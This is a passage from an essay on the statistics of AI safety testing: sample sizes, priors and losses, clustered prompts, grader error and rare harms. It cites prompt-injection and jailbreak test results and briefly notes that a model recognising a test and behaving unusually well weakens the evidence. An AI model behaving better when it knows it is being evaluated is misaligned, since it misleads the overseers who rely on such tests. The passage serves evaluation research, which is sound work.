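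The 915 in the table understates the effect of moving the two rates closer together. A model with a 0.5% harm rate has only about a 1% chance of producing 915 clean outputs, so requiring that result would hold back almost every safe model. With 5,000 outputs and up to 29 harmful ones allowed, the test removes about 73% of the expected loss, only slightly more than a 1,000-output test removed when the safe rate was 0.1%.

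Real harm rates can take any value, and how serious an error is usually depends on how far the rate is from the threshold. Releasing a model with a harm rate of 1.01% is hardly worse than releasing one at 0.99%. The two-rate example ignores this and treats every false pass as equally serious. If errors become gradually more serious with distance from the threshold, the developer can tolerate mistakes about models close to it, and needs fewer outputs than if every mistake were equally serious.

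### Adding a restricted release

A developer often has a third option, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers or with stronger filters. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes an approval process for AI systems in companies in which a system can be rejected, approved conditionally or approved for wide use. The required testing increases with the system's autonomy and the seriousness of its possible mistakes, from at least 100 graded items at the lowest level to adversarial testing and independent validation at the highest.

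To see how a third option affects n, suppose that restricted release costs 10 if the model is unsafe, a tenth of the loss from full release. If the model is safe, the restriction costs 0.3, because some customers have to wait. The developer compares three expected losses:

- full release: 100 × P(unsafe)
- restricted release: 10 × P(unsafe) + 0.3 × P(safe)
- holding the model: P(safe)

Restricted release is better than holding when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 0.7 to 10, or about 1 to 14. Starting from even odds, with the same harm rates of 1% and 0.1%, 294 clean outputs are enough to justify restricted release. When the only choices were full release and holding, full release needed 509, so a test of 500 outputs was worthless. With restricted release as an option, the same test removes about 36% of the expected loss.

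However, the new option makes full release harder to justify. Full release now has to be better than restricted release as well as holding, which requires odds of at most 0.3/90, or 1 in 300, and therefore 631 clean outputs instead of 509. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) has a similar example about bank loans. A bank that can ask for a further review should approve an applicant only if the probability of repayment is at least 94.7%. If it could only approve or reject, the cut-off would be about 77% with the same losses.

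A restricted release helps only if it avoids enough of both losses. Let a be its cost if the model is unsafe and b its cost if the model is safe. It reduces the n needed for some form of release when

a/L + b < 1

In the example, this sum is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the restrictions prevented only a fifth of the harm and still caused a loss of 0.3 when the model was safe, the sum would be 1.1, and restricted release would never be the best choice. A developer therefore needs evidence that the restrictions work before relying on them to justify a smaller test.

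Restricted release can also produce evidence for the later decision on full release. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies small trials that determine which treatments go on to a larger one. If the larger trial reliably removes harmful treatments, letting one through the small trial matters less, and researchers can focus more aggressively on the groups where they expect the largest benefits. The same reasoning supports a smaller test before a restricted release, provided the developer can detect harm during that release and withdraw the model before the harm becomes serious. Vetted customers may not use the model as the public would, so a restricted release without detected harm doesn't guarantee a safe full release.

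### Disagreement about losses and priors

The main objection to this approach is that people can't agree on the inputs. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, observe that Bayesian statisticians have long struggled to say how to choose priors, and suggest that decision makers often have no credible prior. The loss ratio may be even more contentious for AI, because the company receives much of the benefit from a release while other people may suffer much of the harm.

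A developer who uses a fixed test still makes these choices implicitly. Take the zero-failure plan with 299 outputs, and suppose again that the possible harm rates are 1% and 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.067 after a clean test and 0.67 after one harmful output. Releasing the model in the first case and holding it in the second makes sense only if L × prior odds is between about 1.5 and 15. With even prior odds, a developer who uses this plan is acting as though a false pass were about 1.5 to 15 times as bad as a false hold.

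A developer can also change the implied losses unintentionally. The plan that allows two harmful outputs in 628 has the same false-pass rate, but with even prior odds, it makes sense only if L is between about 0.3 and 2.9. If L is 100, a developer that tests 628 outputs should still allow no harmful outputs, which would lower the chance of a false pass to about 0.2%.

This reply shows that everyone who uses a pass rule takes a position on losses and priors, but it doesn't settle which position is right. Reporting the evidence separately from the decision would help. *AGO AI Quality Gate* separates the two in its release checks, and *CATWAY* (2026) does so for decisions by robots. If a developer reports one harmful output in 1,000, release is justified for anyone who puts L × prior odds at 844 or less. A reader who starts with even odds would accept the release at any loss ratio up to 844,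 and one who starts 90% sure that the model is unsafe would accept it up to about 94. Disagreement about losses and priors affects the decision only if some people put L × prior odds above 844 and others don't.

Companies set losses and priors for some decisions. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether to launch or roll back changes to Amazon's supply chain. Managers state how much of one outcome, such as profit, they would trade for another, and the prior comes from more than 70 earlier experiments. The example shows that using stated losses and priors is practical, but the managers who set the trade-offs all worked for the company bearing most of the consequences. An AI developer has fewer comparable releases to draw on, and it can't decide on behalf of outsiders how much their losses matter.

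Manski and Tetenov recommend choosing the sample size by maximum regret, which doesn't require a prior. Regret is the expected loss from not knowing which action is best, and maximum regret is the largest such loss across all possible states of the world. In the two-rate example with L at 100, holding every model has a maximum regret of 1, because the model may be safe. Testing 500 outputs and releasing the model if none are harmful lowers this to 0.66. Testing 1,000 and releasing it if at most one is harmful lowers it to 0.26. The 500-output test is therefore useful by this standard, although it is worthless to a developer who starts with even odds.

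In the product-testing example, Azevedo and colleagues found that sample sizes based on maximum regret gave profits fairly close to the best possible when testing was cheap. When testing was most expensive, they gave a loss, and the firm would have done better not to test. The method is a reasonable choice when nobody can defend a prior, but it still needs a loss ratio. If L in the two-rate example were 1,000 instead of 100, the maximum regret of the 500-output test would be about 6.6, which is worse than holding every model without testing.

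## What counts as one independent sample

All the sample sizes so far assume independent outputs, and Kaur limits the results on benchmark size to roughly independent trials. But testers often send each prompt several times or write ten versions of one request, and outputs that share a prompt or request tend to get the same label. So 1,000 outputs may give no more information about the harmful-output rate than 300 independent ones.

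### Variation between prompts and within them

Suppose a test of 400 outputs consists of 40 prompts sent ten times each. If all ten outputs from each prompt always get the same label, the repeats add nothing and the test has only 40 independent outputs. If every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful output, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt and the test has 400. Most tests fall between these extremes.

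To see where a test falls, give each prompt its own harm rate, θ. The overall rate p is the average of θ over the prompt distribution, and the variance of a single output has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of θ between prompts + average of θ(1 − θ) within prompts

Let r be the share of this total that comes from differences between prompts. It is also the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt. If each cluster (here, the outputs to one prompt) contains m outputs, the variance of the observed rate is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

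design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The formula includes m − 1 because each output is correlated with the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of test outputs. If r is 0.1, clusters of 10 have a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With clusters of 25, the design effect is 3.4, and 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 294.

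A small r can matter a great deal when the clusters are large. In Anthropic's test of hidden instructions against Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. If each scenario had 200 attempts, these counts imply an r of only about 0.07 but a design effect of about 15. As evidence about scenarios in general, the 2,800 attempts are then worth roughly 190 independent ones. (This estimate is crude, because it depends on a single bad scenario.)

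### A clean test made of clusters

The beta-binomial model goes further than the design effect and gives the probability of every possible count. It assumes that the harm rates of different prompts follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), and that repeated outputs to one prompt are independent given that prompt's rate. The probability of k harmful outputs among the m from one prompt is then

P(k) = C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b)

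where B(a, b) is the area under the curve θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. The average harm rate is a/(a + b), and r is 1/(a + b + 1). In earlier calculations the beta distribution described the developer's uncertainty about one rate, whereas here it describes real differences among prompts.

If the average rate is 1% and r is 0.1, then a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. The chance that ten outputs from one prompt are all harmless is 93.2%, and the chance that all 400 outputs from 40 such prompts are harmless is 6.0%. If the 400 outputs were independent, that chance would be 1.8%.

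A quicker method is to put the effective number, 211, into the formula for independent outputs. This gives a chance of a clean test of 0.99²¹¹, or 12%, twice the beta-binomial answer. The two differ because the design effect matches only the variance of the count, not the probability that the count is zero. Even the beta-binomial answer depends on the assumed distribution of harm rates across prompts. If 9.2% of prompts had a harm rate of 10.9% and the rest never produced harm, p and r would be the same, but the chance of a clean test would be 7.5%. That is the highest chance possible with this p and r, so the quick method is more cautious than necessary here.

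The table shows 95% upper bounds for the running example's 400 clean outputs, arranged in four ways, with r at 0.1.

| Arrangement | Effective number | Bound using the effective number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 output each | 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 80 prompts, 5 outputs each | 286 | 1.04% | 0.90% |
| 40 prompts, 10 outputs each | 211 | 1.41% | 1.07% |
| 16 prompts, 25 outputs each | 118 | 2.51% | 1.51% |

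With 80 prompts, the model passes a 1% threshold under the beta-binomial method but fails under the quick method. If r were 0.2, it would fail under both, so a developer with a result this close would do better to add prompts.

A test with no harmful outputs also gives no information about r, since every prompt has the same result. The developer has to estimate r from a test that did produce harmful outputs, such as one on an earlier model or with harder prompts, and should check how the bound changes if r is higher. With 40 prompts and an r of 0.5, the beta-binomial bound is 2.5%.

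### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example of a count that doesn't show how harmful responses cluster by prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had been flagged, which is 1.2% of prompts. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%, so the count doesn't establish whether the rate per response was above or below a 1% threshold.

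The rate per prompt is still usable. Each prompt counts once, so if the prompts are independent, the exact 95% upper bound is about 2.8%. But this bound applies to the chance that a prompt is flagged after five tries, and a developer that samples ten responses per prompt should expect a higher figure from the same model. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have let readers calculate both rates and estimate r.

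### More prompts or more repeats

With M prompts and m outputs for each, the squared standard error of the harm rate is

p(1 − p)/M × [r + (1 − r)/m]

More repeats shrink only the second term in the brackets, so the effective number can't exceed M/r however many repeats the developer collects. For 40 prompts with an r of 0.1, that limit is 400. More prompts shrink both terms, so if suitable prompts cost nothing to obtain, the best plan is to use each one once.

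Good prompts often do cost something, because experts have to write and check them. Let A be the cost of adding a prompt and B the cost of generating and grading an output. The number of outputs per prompt that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is about

m = √((A/B) × (1 − r)/r)

If a prompt costs $9 and an output $1, this gives nine outputs per prompt when r is 0.1 and three when r is 0.5. The table shows the results for a budget of $7,200.

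| Outputs per prompt | Prompts | Total outputs | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 9 | 400 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 720 |
| 25 | 211 | 5,275 | 1,551 | 406 |

Three outputs per prompt is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know r, since it does fairly well in both columns. It also provides the repeated outputs needed to estimate r.

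This assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger set. If the developer wants the average rate on just these 400 prompts, differences between them cause no sampling error, and repeating each prompt more times keeps reducing the error toward zero. The result then applies only to those prompts, which may not resemble real use.

### What studies of repeated outputs found

In Larsen's study of seeds and temperatures, each model answered 876 prompts 20 times. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. At temperature 0, where repeats are often near-copies, one response matched the majority label of five for 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

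One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate, even though some responses will be untypical for their prompts. With a budget of 876 responses, testing all 876 prompts once gives a more precise average than testing 292 of them three times. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, which is sensible for labelling each prompt correctly, but estimating the average doesn't require knowing each prompt's majority label.

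The same data suggest that r can be well above 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its responses. On the 112 prompts that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright requests, the compliance rate was 45.9%, enough to account for nearly all of the model's fully compliant responses. If both figures come from the same labels, r is at least 0.4, and the model's 17,520 responses are equivalent to at most about 2,000 independent ones.

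*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used far fewer prompts and many more repeats. It sent about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, to four models. It compared three responses per prompt with 100 at temperature 0, and also took 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Every model had a smaller share of prompts with no failures after the longer test. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of passing all three tries but only a 37% chance of passing all 100.

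Broadwater found diminishing returns after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. The design effect explains this. With 90 prompts and an r of 0.1, the effective number of independent responses is 621 at 20 responses per prompt, 763 at 50 and 826 at 100. Going from 50 to 100 therefore takes 4,500 more responses but adds the equivalent of only 63 independent ones. By then, the definition of a failure mattered much more than extra responses. Gemma 3N E4B's failure rate was 4.3 times that of GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful responses counted, 11.4 times when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times when gibberish counted as well.

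### Choosing which prompts to repeat

A test can repeat some prompts more than others. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own beta distribution and update it after every output. Their program then picks the prompt whose next output is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They mainly estimate the number of prompts on which the model behaves as desired more often than some minimum, such as 95% of the time. Once a prompt is clearly above or below the minimum, the program stops sampling it.

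On two agentic benchmarks, one with 15 household tasks and one with 27 web-search questions, this method needed 43–44% fewer outputs on average than cycling through the prompts in order. It made little difference on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench when the minimum refusal rate was 95%. GPT-4o mini consistently refused nearly all of those prompts, but confirming a rate that high takes many refusals. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, compared with 13 for a rate above 80%. When the minimum was 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer outputs on JailbreakBench.

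These savings don't carry over directly to an average harm rate. Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as fixed, so extra outputs can't show how the model would behave on other prompts. A developer that repeats some prompts more than others also has to calculate each prompt's harm rate and average those rates, instead of pooling the outputs. Suppose 99 prompts get one harmless output each, and the hundredth gets 101 outputs, 50 of them harmful. The pooled rate is 25%, but the average rate across prompts is about 0.5%.

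Repeating each prompt helps a developer who is worried about the worst prompt, because the average rate doesn't show how often that prompt gets a harmful answer. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that at least one harmful prompt had a refusal rate below 2%, which means that anyone who found it would get a harmful answer almost every time.

### When the grader is wrong

Repeated outputs can reveal mistakes by the grader as well as variation in the model. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature 0. The AI grader labeled the identical responses inconsistently on 9 of these prompts. Repeated grading won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

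Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on the rule that defines harm. If the rule is simply the AI grader's verdict, the grader can't be wrong. More often, the developer wants to know what careful human reviewers would call harmful and uses the AI grader because it is cheaper. Two error rates then matter. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The grader's measured rate is

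measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true harm rate is 0.1%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate will flag about 0.59% of outputs. In 10,000 outputs, it would flag about 59, of which 50 would be harmless. Collecting a million outputs would only measure the 0.59% more precisely. A model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 74% chance of passing the 299-output test with a perfect grader, but only a 17% chance with this one.

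For rare harms, false positives usually distort the rate more than missed harms do. Missing a tenth of the harmful outputs lowers the measured rate by a tenth, but false positives can multiply it several times. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where an AI model labels a daily sample of what users see. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Pinterest therefore writes its grading instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while holding sensitivity above a minimum.

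### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula above for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

In the example, (0.59% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%) recovers the true rate of 0.1%. The developer estimates s and f from a calibration set, a group of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. The correction needs the grader to flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). It becomes unstable if s and f are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because dividing by a small number magnifies errors.

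*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration labels and a grader that was right 90% of the time on one class and 70% on the other. For all but a few values of the true rate, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained it, while corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

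The corrected rate has three sources of uncertainty. If the test and calibration samples are independent, as the large-sample theory in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes, its variance is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + p² × Var(s) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)] / (s − f)²

When p is small, uncertainty about the sensitivity s adds almost nothing to the variance of the corrected rate because it is multiplied by p², while uncertainty about the false-positive rate f counts nearly in full. Suppose the developer grades 10,000 test outputs and estimates s from 100 harmful calibration outputs and f from 1,000 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 0.1%, but its standard error is 0.26 percentage points, and f contributes about 89% of the variance. An unlimited number of test outputs would lower the standard error only to 0.25 points. Keeping the 10,000 test outputs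 but labelling 20,000 harmless calibration outputs instead of 1,000 would lower it to 0.10 points.

That is a lot of human labelling, and people could label the test outputs directly instead. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of a fixed number of human labels. By their formulas, calibration in this example would need about six times as many labels as direct labelling to reach the same precision, even with unlimited AI grading. A corrected AI grader does better when harm is common or the grader makes very few mistakes.

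Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the harm rate that people find in a labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's flag rates in that sample and in the full test. Lee and colleagues show that the resulting estimate can be biased if the labelled set and the test contain different shares of harmful outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the shares to differ, so a developer can fill a calibration set with harmful outputs from a less safe model. It still assumes that the grader detects harm equally well in both sets. If the less safe model's harmful answers are more blatant than those in the test, the estimate of the grader's sensitivity will be too high.

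### Reviewing the flagged outputs

When flags are rare, people can check all of them. In the example, they would review 59 outputs, discard 50 as false positives and confirm nine. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.09% by the sensitivity gives 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 points if the sensitivity is known. That error is about an eighth of the 0.26 points above because false positives no longer affect the estimate, and the review takes far less work.

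The reviewers have to be reliable too. In two policy areas at Pinterest, the majority vote of three human reviewers scored 2.7 and 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false positives. Dobi and colleagues also report that false positives are rarely harmless material and usually fall close to the policy line, where a single reviewer is least reliable.

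Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the harmful outputs that the grader missed. In the example, about one remains among the 9,941 unflagged outputs. People would have to read nearly all of those to be confident of finding it, unless they sampled the most suspicious ones. The developer therefore usually has to estimate the grader's sensitivity from a separate set of known harmful outputs.

### Missed harms and clean tests

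A test with no flags has no false positives, but it can still have missed harms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an AI grader that caught only about 20% of the failure patterns in agents handling transactions, and flagged nothing in one batch. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct for the misses in that batch, because it turns a measured rate of zero into an estimate of zero or below. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a 0% flag rate doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

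If human labels show how sensitive the grader is, the developer can divide the usual upper bound by that sensitivity. When the grader flags none of 400 outputs, the bound rises from 0.746% to 0.83% at 90% sensitivity and to 3.7% at 20%. To bring the bound below 1% with no flagged outputs, a test needs 332 outputs at 90% sensitivity and 1,497 at 20%, compared with 299 for a grader that misses nothing.

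The grader's sensitivity is also an estimate, often a rough one. Suppose the grader caught 45 of 50 known harmful outputs. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the test and 2.5% for the sensitivity. The upper bound on the flag rate is then 0.92%, and the lower bound on the sensitivity is 78%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 1.17% on the harmful-output rate. The model no longer passes, even though the grader flagged nothing in the test and its estimated sensitivity was 90%.

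Clustering and grader error can also occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both when it uses an AI grader to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers are similar. Each of 10,000 repetitions draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each paper together. It then draws new values for the grader's error rates, based on 164 calibration pairs, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A safety tester could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

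This procedure fails when a test has no flagged outputs, because every resample will also have none. The developer can instead start from the beta-binomial bound, which was 1.07% for 40 prompts with ten clean outputs each and an r of 0.1. A known sensitivity of 90% raises that bound to about 1.2%.

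## Why rare harms defeat small samples

A few hundred outputs are enough to test a limit of 1 in 100, which most of the examples so far use. For the most serious harms, such as practical help with a biological weapon, a developer may want a limit of 1 in 100,000 or lower. At 1 in 100,000, a zero-failure test needs 299,572 independent outputs instead of 299, because the number grows as 1/p*.

To estimate a harmful-output rate to within 20% of its true value at 95% confidence, testers need to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 harmful outputs. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, that takes about 9.6 million test outputs.

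Smaller tests usually find no harmful outputs, whether or not the model is safe. The table, from Kaur, gives the chance of finding none.

| True harm rate | 250 outputs | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
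| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of producing no harmful outputs in a test of 10,000. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the chance is 99%, so a test that finds no harmful outputs hardly distinguishes the two.

### From the test to deployment

If a test finds no harmful outputs in 3,000 samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is just under 0.1%. The model could still produce about 10,000 harmful outputs a day if it gives 10 million responses a day.

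A developer can also calculate the chance that deployment stays clean. With a uniform prior and n clean test outputs, the probability that the next m outputs are all harmless is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If a test produces 3,000 clean outputs and nothing else is known about the harmful-output rate, the probability that all further outputs will be clean is about 50% for the next 3,000 and 0.3% for the next million. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the same pattern for software that runs continuously. If it has run for some time without failing, and the observer has no other information, it has an even chance of running for as long again.

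AI models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that might handle billions of queries a day. A jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing might still work once in a million attempts.

Heavy use can also justify very strict limits. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems in civil aircraft. If a system only just met this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

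### Rare outputs that cause most of the loss

A harm rate counts every harmful output equally, so it can badly misrepresent the expected loss when severity varies widely. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 causes $100 of damage and 1 in 10 million causes $100 million. The common harm costs an average of 10 cents per output and the rare one costs $10, so the rare harm accounts for 99% of the expected loss.

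A test of 10,000 outputs would find about ten of the common harms and have a 99.9% chance of missing the rare one. The developer would then estimate the loss at about 10 cents per output, roughly 100 times too low. The usual 95% margin of error would be only about 6 cents, because it is calculated from the variation in the sample, which would contain no large losses.

Severity scales for AI harm also cover a wide range. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, "substantial" financial harm starts at $1 million and catastrophic harm means more than $100 billion. A $100 billion loss that is 100,000 times rarer than a $1 million loss contributes as much to the expected loss.

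*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that AI losses are likely to have such a heavy tail. It finds that models' accuracy and alignment have been improving while the worst incidents have become more severe. Three providers also account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. A test that only counts harmful outputs doesn't measure severity. Srivastava therefore asks developers to examine at least one severe but plausible scenario for each high-consequence harm, even if they can't assign the scenario a probability. Unlike an average, this at least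 shows whether anyone could contain the damage.

### When the prior decides

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the running example's 400 clean outputs barely change a developer's confidence that the harm rate exceeds the threshold. Under a uniform prior, that confidence falls from 99.999% to 99.6%.

A more optimistic developer might start with a Beta(1, 300,000) prior, which adds 299,999 imaginary clean outputs to the uniform prior. The probability that the rate exceeds the threshold is then 4.98% before the test and 4.96% after it. If the rule is to release the model when this probability is below 5%, the model would have passed without a test.

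The two developers have the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. About 300,000 real clean outputs would bring the first developer's probability down to 5%, but until then each decision mostly reflects that developer's prior. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example from software. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing.

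### Kaur's boundary

Kaur calculates the harm rate below which no affordable test can provide a chosen amount of evidence. The calculation starts with the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

((1 − unsafe rate)/(1 − safe rate))ⁿ

Kaur usually sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, an unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as a safe one to produce no harmful outputs in 520 samples. A clean test therefore lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, the probability falls only to 49.9%.

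Let N be the largest number of outputs the developer can afford, τ the likelihood ratio a clean test has to reach, and r the safe rate divided by the unsafe rate. The boundary is approximately

ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

If N is 100,000 and r is one-half, a clean test can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only when the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer with even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100 needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which requires an unsafe rate above about 1 in 11,000. When a harm is too rare to meet the developer's threshold, Kaur recommends stating that clean results can't establish safety and relying on other kinds of evidence.

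When the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, finding one harmful output in a sample of 520 nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, whereas finding none lowers them by about 0.3%. A test of this size is therefore still worth running to search for problems, even though a clean result provides almost no reassurance.

The boundary depends on Kaur's assumption that the outputs are roughly independent. Clustering would raise the boundary by making clean results more likely. The boundary also assumes a fixed grading rule. A stricter rule that counts borderline responses would give a higher harm rate, perhaps above the boundary, but the test would then measure a broader kind of harm.

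The choice of rates has a limited effect on the boundary for halving the odds. If a safe model never produced the harm, the boundary would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000. If the safe rate were 90% of the unsafe rate, the boundary would rise to about 7 in 100,000.

The limit of 100,000 outputs is the most debatable assumption. It is generous when experts grade the outputs or an agent works for hours on each one. When a computer can generate and grade short answers cheaply, ten million outputs may be affordable, which would lower the boundary to about 1 in 7 million. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar change in software testing. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was increasingly whether the test equipment and the program checking the results were reliable.

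### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compares eight public test suites with these requirements. Most are large enough for a clean result to support a 1-in-100 threshold, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT would produce a clean result 73% of the time, and even the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would produce one 12% of the time. Supporting a 1-in-100,000 threshold takes more than 140 times as many outputs as that suite has items.

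The suites do worse at detecting improvements. When the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, their chance of detecting the change ranges from 15% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). When the rate falls from 8% to 4%, half the suites have at least an 80% chance of detecting the change.

These results depend only on sample size and assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. They also make some suites look more useful than they are. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, the largest of the eight suites, is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't test whether a model writes harmful answers. The version Kaur counts also leaves out questions with highly sensitive keywords.

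### A more discriminating test

A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Each failure of Kaur's hypothetical attack campaign, described earlier, divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a safe model at half that rate, a developer would need about 4,400 clean outputs from ordinary prompts to get the same evidence.

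If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, five independent failures divide those odds by only 7.6.

Testers also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts, because the expert adjusts each prompt to the previous reply. Another independent trial has to start again with a different expert or random seed and no information from earlier campaigns. If the model recognises the test and behaves unusually well, a campaign that elicits no harmful output would be weaker evidence of safety than calculated.

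Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. They are a reason to invest in better attacks, but they don't describe any real campaign.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers have faced the same problem for decades. By the even-odds calculation, someone with no prior knowledge of an aircraft system would need to see it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure before giving it an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing a system before it entered service could not establish this level of reliability.

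Fixing the failures that testing reveals has diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Developers who retrain a model after each harmful output may see the same pattern. They also have to check that retraining hasn't introduced new problems.

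Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did similar calculations for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring that death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

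Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take only a few million injury-free miles. An AI test suite can likewise be large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would still remain.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

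Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied that a car's developer usually has good evidence of safety before road testing begins. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses that evidence without requiring a full prior. The assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

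For a clean test, the least favourable prior puts all the confidence exactly at the goal, g, and all the doubt just above the threshold, p*. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the goal has been met, the confidence that the rate is below the threshold after n clean outputs is at least

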